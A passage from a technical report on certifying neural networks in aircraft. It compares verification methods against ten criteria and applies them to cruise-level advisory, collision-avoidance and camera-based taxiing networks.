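2. **Form of the requirement.** A proof needs a condition that a program can evaluate from the inputs and outputs. If someone has to look at the picture to decide whether the output is right, rule out proof for that requirement.
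3. **Kind of guarantee.** A proof gives a universal guarantee, a statistical test gives a probabilistic one, and a search that finds no failure gives none. Applicants should work out the number of trials before they choose a statistical method. If they can't collect about 3/p₀ independent trials, the test can't support the claim alone.
4. **Region covered.** Estimate how often inputs in service will fall outside the region where the guarantee holds. If that is more often than the permitted failure rate, the method can't be the main evidence.
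5. **Assumptions.** Some assumptions are easy to check in flight, such as that every input lies within its permitted range. Reject a method that depends on an assumption nobody can test before approval or monitor afterwards.
6. **Scale and architecture.** Contest results are only a rough guide, so engineers should try the tool on their own network with a few typical properties. Reject it if it doesn't support one of the network's layers or if it leaves essential properties unsettled.
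7. **Trained or inference model.** Reject a result about the trained model if nobody can limit how far the inference model differs from it.
8. **Trust in the tool.** A result that a second, simpler program can check is worth more than one that depends on the tool being right. Reject a tool if nobody can check its results and its qualification tests would rarely expose a wrong answer.
9. **Credit.** Before running a tool, the applicant should name the objective, requirement or failure condition that the result will support. If there is none, leave the tool to the developers. Neuron coverage belongs there. In MLEAP's damage detector, it showed the same trends with and without artificially altered pictures, which the team took as a sign that the model had learned nothing from them. This is useful during development, but it supports no claim about the finished model.
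10. **Cost of repetition.** Developers have to repeat most of the evidence after retraining. If a method takes longer than the time between versions, use it only on the final one. For statistical tests, the cost may include a fresh test set.

The table applies these criteria to the five approaches in their usual form.

| Criterion | Proofs about the network | Statistical testing | Coverage and search | Model of the control loop | Verified monitor |
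|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness addressed | None, but can cover every value in a set | Inputs in service | None, unless weighted by probability | Inputs over time, the component's own draws | Any that affects the network's output |
| Formal property needed | Yes, on inputs and outputs | No, only a way to judge each output | No, only a pass rule or score | Yes, on the aircraft's state | Yes, on the aircraft's state |
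| Guarantee | Universal | Probabilistic | None | Probabilistic, if the model is right | Universal, if sensors and recovery work |
| Region covered | Whole ODD for few inputs, tiny regions for images | The conditions sampled | The cases run | The states modelled | States from which recovery is possible |
| Main assumption | The constraints describe the software on board | Tests are independent and representative | The parameter list or simulator is realistic | Error rates are right and persistent errors are included | The monitor's sensors don't fail with the network |
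| Check in service | Easy, by input ranges | Partial, by comparing inputs with test data | Partial, by logging new conditions | Partial, by comparing error rates | Partial, by comparing sensors |
| Scale | Small networks, or local claims about large ones | Any network | Any network | Limited by the number of states | Any network |
| Model examined | Usually the trained model | Either | Either | A table of measured errors | Neither |
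| Trust in the tool | Certificate or qualification | A second program repeats the count | Anyone can replay a failure | Needs sound numerical methods | Conventional software evidence |
| Main credit | LM-10, LM-12, LM-13 | LM-04, LM-09, LM-14 | LM-10, LM-13, LM-16 | Safety assessment | Safety assessment |
| After retraining | Rerun the proofs | Retest, perhaps on new data | Replay old failures and search again | Measure the error rates again | Little, if the monitor is independent |

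### When two kinds of evidence add strength

Galibert and colleagues recommend combining techniques. A second technique adds less if the same mistake could affect both. Suppose each of two techniques would wrongly support a false claim 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong together 1% of the time. If half of each technique's 10% comes from a shared assumption and the rest is independent, both would be wrong together about 5.3% of the time, which is about half as often as one technique alone.

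Using two verifiers to prove the same property from the same file protects against a programming mistake in either one, but not against rounding errors if both assume exact arithmetic. Similarly, an error rate and a conformal prediction range calculated from the same pictures both depend on those pictures being representative. A search for failures and a model of the control loop share a weakness if they use the same image generator.

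Combined evidence is strongest when one piece tests an assumption behind another. A proof over a range of inputs assumes that inputs stay in that range, and a few lines of conventional code can check this in flight. A proof about the trained model assumes that conversion changes the model little, which engineers can check by bounding the difference between the trained and converted models. Agogino and colleagues ask for this kind of support when engineers replace a network with a statistical abstraction in a system model. The applicant then needs to show, with data, that the abstraction is faithful and that the data represent the intended use.

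Before adding another method, engineers can list the assumptions that would have to be false for all the existing evidence to be misleading. If the new method depends on the same assumptions, the effort is better spent testing one of them.

### A cruise-level advisory network

In Recommended Cruise Level, a DAL D function, a small network replaces a slow algorithm. A similar network might have a dozen inputs, such as the aircraft's weight and the winds at several altitudes, and have to stay within 1,000 feet of the algorithm's answer.

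The network is deterministic, so randomness comes mainly from the flights it is used on. A program can check the 1,000-foot requirement for any one input, but proving it for all inputs with a network verifier is hard because engineers would also have to encode the original algorithm as constraints. DAL D doesn't require such a proof, and engineers can use the algorithm to label as many test cases as they want.

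Statistical testing is therefore the main method. Engineers draw cases from recorded flights, run the inference model on the aircraft's hardware, and compare its outputs with the algorithm's. The test supports LM-09 and LM-14, and a second program can repeat the comparison. After retraining, engineers can simply generate new cases. The main assumption, that the test cases resemble the inputs encountered in service, is unusually easy to check because an operator can record the inputs of real flights and run the slow algorithm on them afterwards.

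Two additions cover the main gaps. The first is testing every pair of ODD ranges and searching for the largest disagreement, to cover unusual combinations that recorded flights may lack. The second is a conventional check on the output that blocks any altitude above the aircraft's limit for its weight. This check guarantees the limit for every input without a network verifier, and it stays valid after retraining.

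The other methods add little here. A model of the control loop suits errors that build up within seconds, but a pilot has time to consider a cruise recommendation. A backup controller has nothing to take over, since the pilot can plan the climb without the network. Stability proofs around individual flights could add support for LM-12, but they are optional because engineers can easily measure the function's errors.

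The evidence could support DAL C. If the aircraft requests one recommendation per flight hour, meeting the target of 10⁻⁵ requires 300,000 cases without a failure, which would take three and a half days at one second per run of the algorithm. A hundred computers could run the 30 million cases for DAL B in about the same time, but the fifth criterion rules out the method as the only evidence at that level. For example, the network might fail in a condition that aircraft meet once in a million flight hours but the test generator produces only once in 100 million cases. The test would probably not include that condition, although it alone would make the failure rate ten times the DAL B target.

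Tests and a search can't establish the largest possible disagreement with the algorithm, because they may miss a worse case. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes in the algorithm itself, or show whether pilots will notice a plausible but poor recommendation.

### A collision-avoidance network

The next component is a set of neural networks like those of ACAS Xu, each with five inputs, that compress a table of advisories. The encounters, the sensors and the pilots' reactions all involve chance, so the applicant needs separate evidence about single advisories and about whole encounters.

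Engineers can state most requirements on single advisories as properties, after checking that the requirements don't contradict one another. In some encounters, more than one advisory is safe. In EASA's example, an aircraft can avoid a head-on intruder by turning either way. A requirement to match the table exactly would count the alternative as an error, so engineers should specify a set of acceptable advisories for such cases.

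The other detail is that the intruder's bearing jumps from 180° to −180° even though its position hardly changes. EASA cites a simulated near mid-air collision in which the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds beforehand, and considers the jump in bearing a likely cause. Proving that the network is stable around a single bearing doesn't show that its advisories at 180° and −180° are compatible. Engineers can make this compatibility a requirement and verify it by treating two copies of the network as one larger network.

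With five inputs, a universal guarantee over the whole ODD is realistic, and conventional code can check in flight that the inputs stay inside it. Engineers can account for rounding by adding a margin to each property or by quantising the networks first. They can use a fast verifier for every new version and produce checkable certificates only for the final one. At the average times Isac and colleagues measured, finding and checking 186 proofs would take about three and a half days, though some runs would not finish and would need another tool. The proofs support LM-10 and LM-12.

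Comparing the networks directly with the table strengthens the evidence because the comparison doesn't depend on the verifier or the list of properties. EASA puts the table at 600 million entries. Running the networks on all of them takes about eight trillion multiplications, which a desktop computer can finish within an hour. The comparison would expose errors like one EASA describes, where a network output a sharp turn for a distant intruder but the table gave a slight one. Engineers can store the corrections in a Safety Net. The proofs then address the space between grid points, which the comparison doesn't test.

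For whole encounters, the best choice is simulation with traffic drawn from radar data, supported by a search for likely collisions. Engineers should run the networks and the original table on the same encounters, because only encounters in which their advisories differ can change the collision rate. The simulation and the table both rely on models of how aircraft behave. If pilots react more slowly than these models predict, the networks and the table may both look safer than they are.

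Neuron coverage is excluded because it supports no requirement, and theoretical generalisation bounds are unnecessary because engineers can count the errors directly. Randomised smoothing would replace a proof with a weaker guarantee and require many more network runs. An out-of-distribution detector is unnecessary because a range check on five numbers is enough.

No proof covers the safety of a long sequence of advisories. The evidence also doesn't show whether the engineers have listed every property that matters or whether the table handles several intruders well. Even so, the evidence could technically support DAL B. It could support DAL A for the compression step if every part of the input space had either a proof of agreement with an approved table or a stored correction, and if the conversion and the tools met the same standard. Under the draft standard and EASA's initial limit, the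 applicant could still claim no more than DAL C.

### A camera-based taxiing function

The last example is a network that finds the centre line in camera images and helps steer the aircraft, as TaxiNet does. Because its errors persist from one image to the next, any method that treats images as independent fails the first criterion.

A centre line is as hard to define in pixels as a runway, so engineers have to specify the aircraft's behaviour instead, for example that it stays within 10 metres of the line. A verified monitor suits this requirement if it uses GPS and inertial sensors instead of the camera and brakes the aircraft before it strays too far.

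The monitor will sometimes miss a failure, so the network still needs a measured failure rate. Suppose that leaving the taxiway counts as a major failure and that each flight lasts an hour and includes one taxi operation. The target is then 10⁻⁵ per operation. Engineers could divide it as follows:

P(excursion) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses the failure) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

For 95% confidence in the product, each factor needs 97.5%. That takes about 3,700 independent taxi operations without a network failure, and about 370 provoked failures, all of which the monitor catches. Ten aircraft flying five times a day would complete the operations in two and a half months. To keep the operations independent, engineers should spread them over many airports and seasons.

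A less reliable network needs a more reliable monitor. The model of TaxiNet gave a 3% chance of an error in good light. At that rate, the monitor could miss no more than one failure in 3,000, and engineers would have to provoke about 11,000 failures to show that it meets this limit.

This calculation would not hold if the monitor shared a camera with the network. If 5% of the network's failures had a cause that also kept the monitor from detecting them, the excursion rate would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the target. The monitor therefore needs separate sensors, and the provoked failures should include some caused by glare, darkness and rain.

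Engineers can use the other methods to improve this evidence. They can model the control loop separately for each lighting condition to see where to restrict the ODD and which conditions need more recordings, but the model's probabilities are too rough to compare with the target. They can also search in a simulator for dangerous combinations to test with a real camera. Agogino and colleagues consider random testing insufficient for a well-trained component and ask for tests at the extremes of the ODD.

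Local stability proofs fail the fourth criterion, and the crater experiment shows how quickly they can become unobtainable as the permitted change grows. They can still help during development. In EASA's presentation, a stability analysis of a heartbeat classifier exposed a wrongly labelled recording, and engineers could check taxiway labels in the same way. For LM-12 and LM-13, the applicant would have to rely mainly on performance measured under added noise, blur and brightness changes.

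With independent sensors, a monitor developed to the same level and enough recorded operations, the evidence could support DAL C. The network would still have to meet the learning assurance objectives for that level, since EASA does not lower a network's level because of the system around it. If the function must also work when GPS is unavailable and inertial estimates have drifted, the monitor loses its independent reference. The evidence then supports DAL D at most, where the crew can take over with no more than a minor effect on safety.

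Nobody has proved that the network recognises the line, or that its failure rate will stay the same at an airport with unfamiliar markings. The evidence also doesn't cover vehicles or people on the taxiway, because neither the network nor a monitor of the aircraft's position is designed to detect them.
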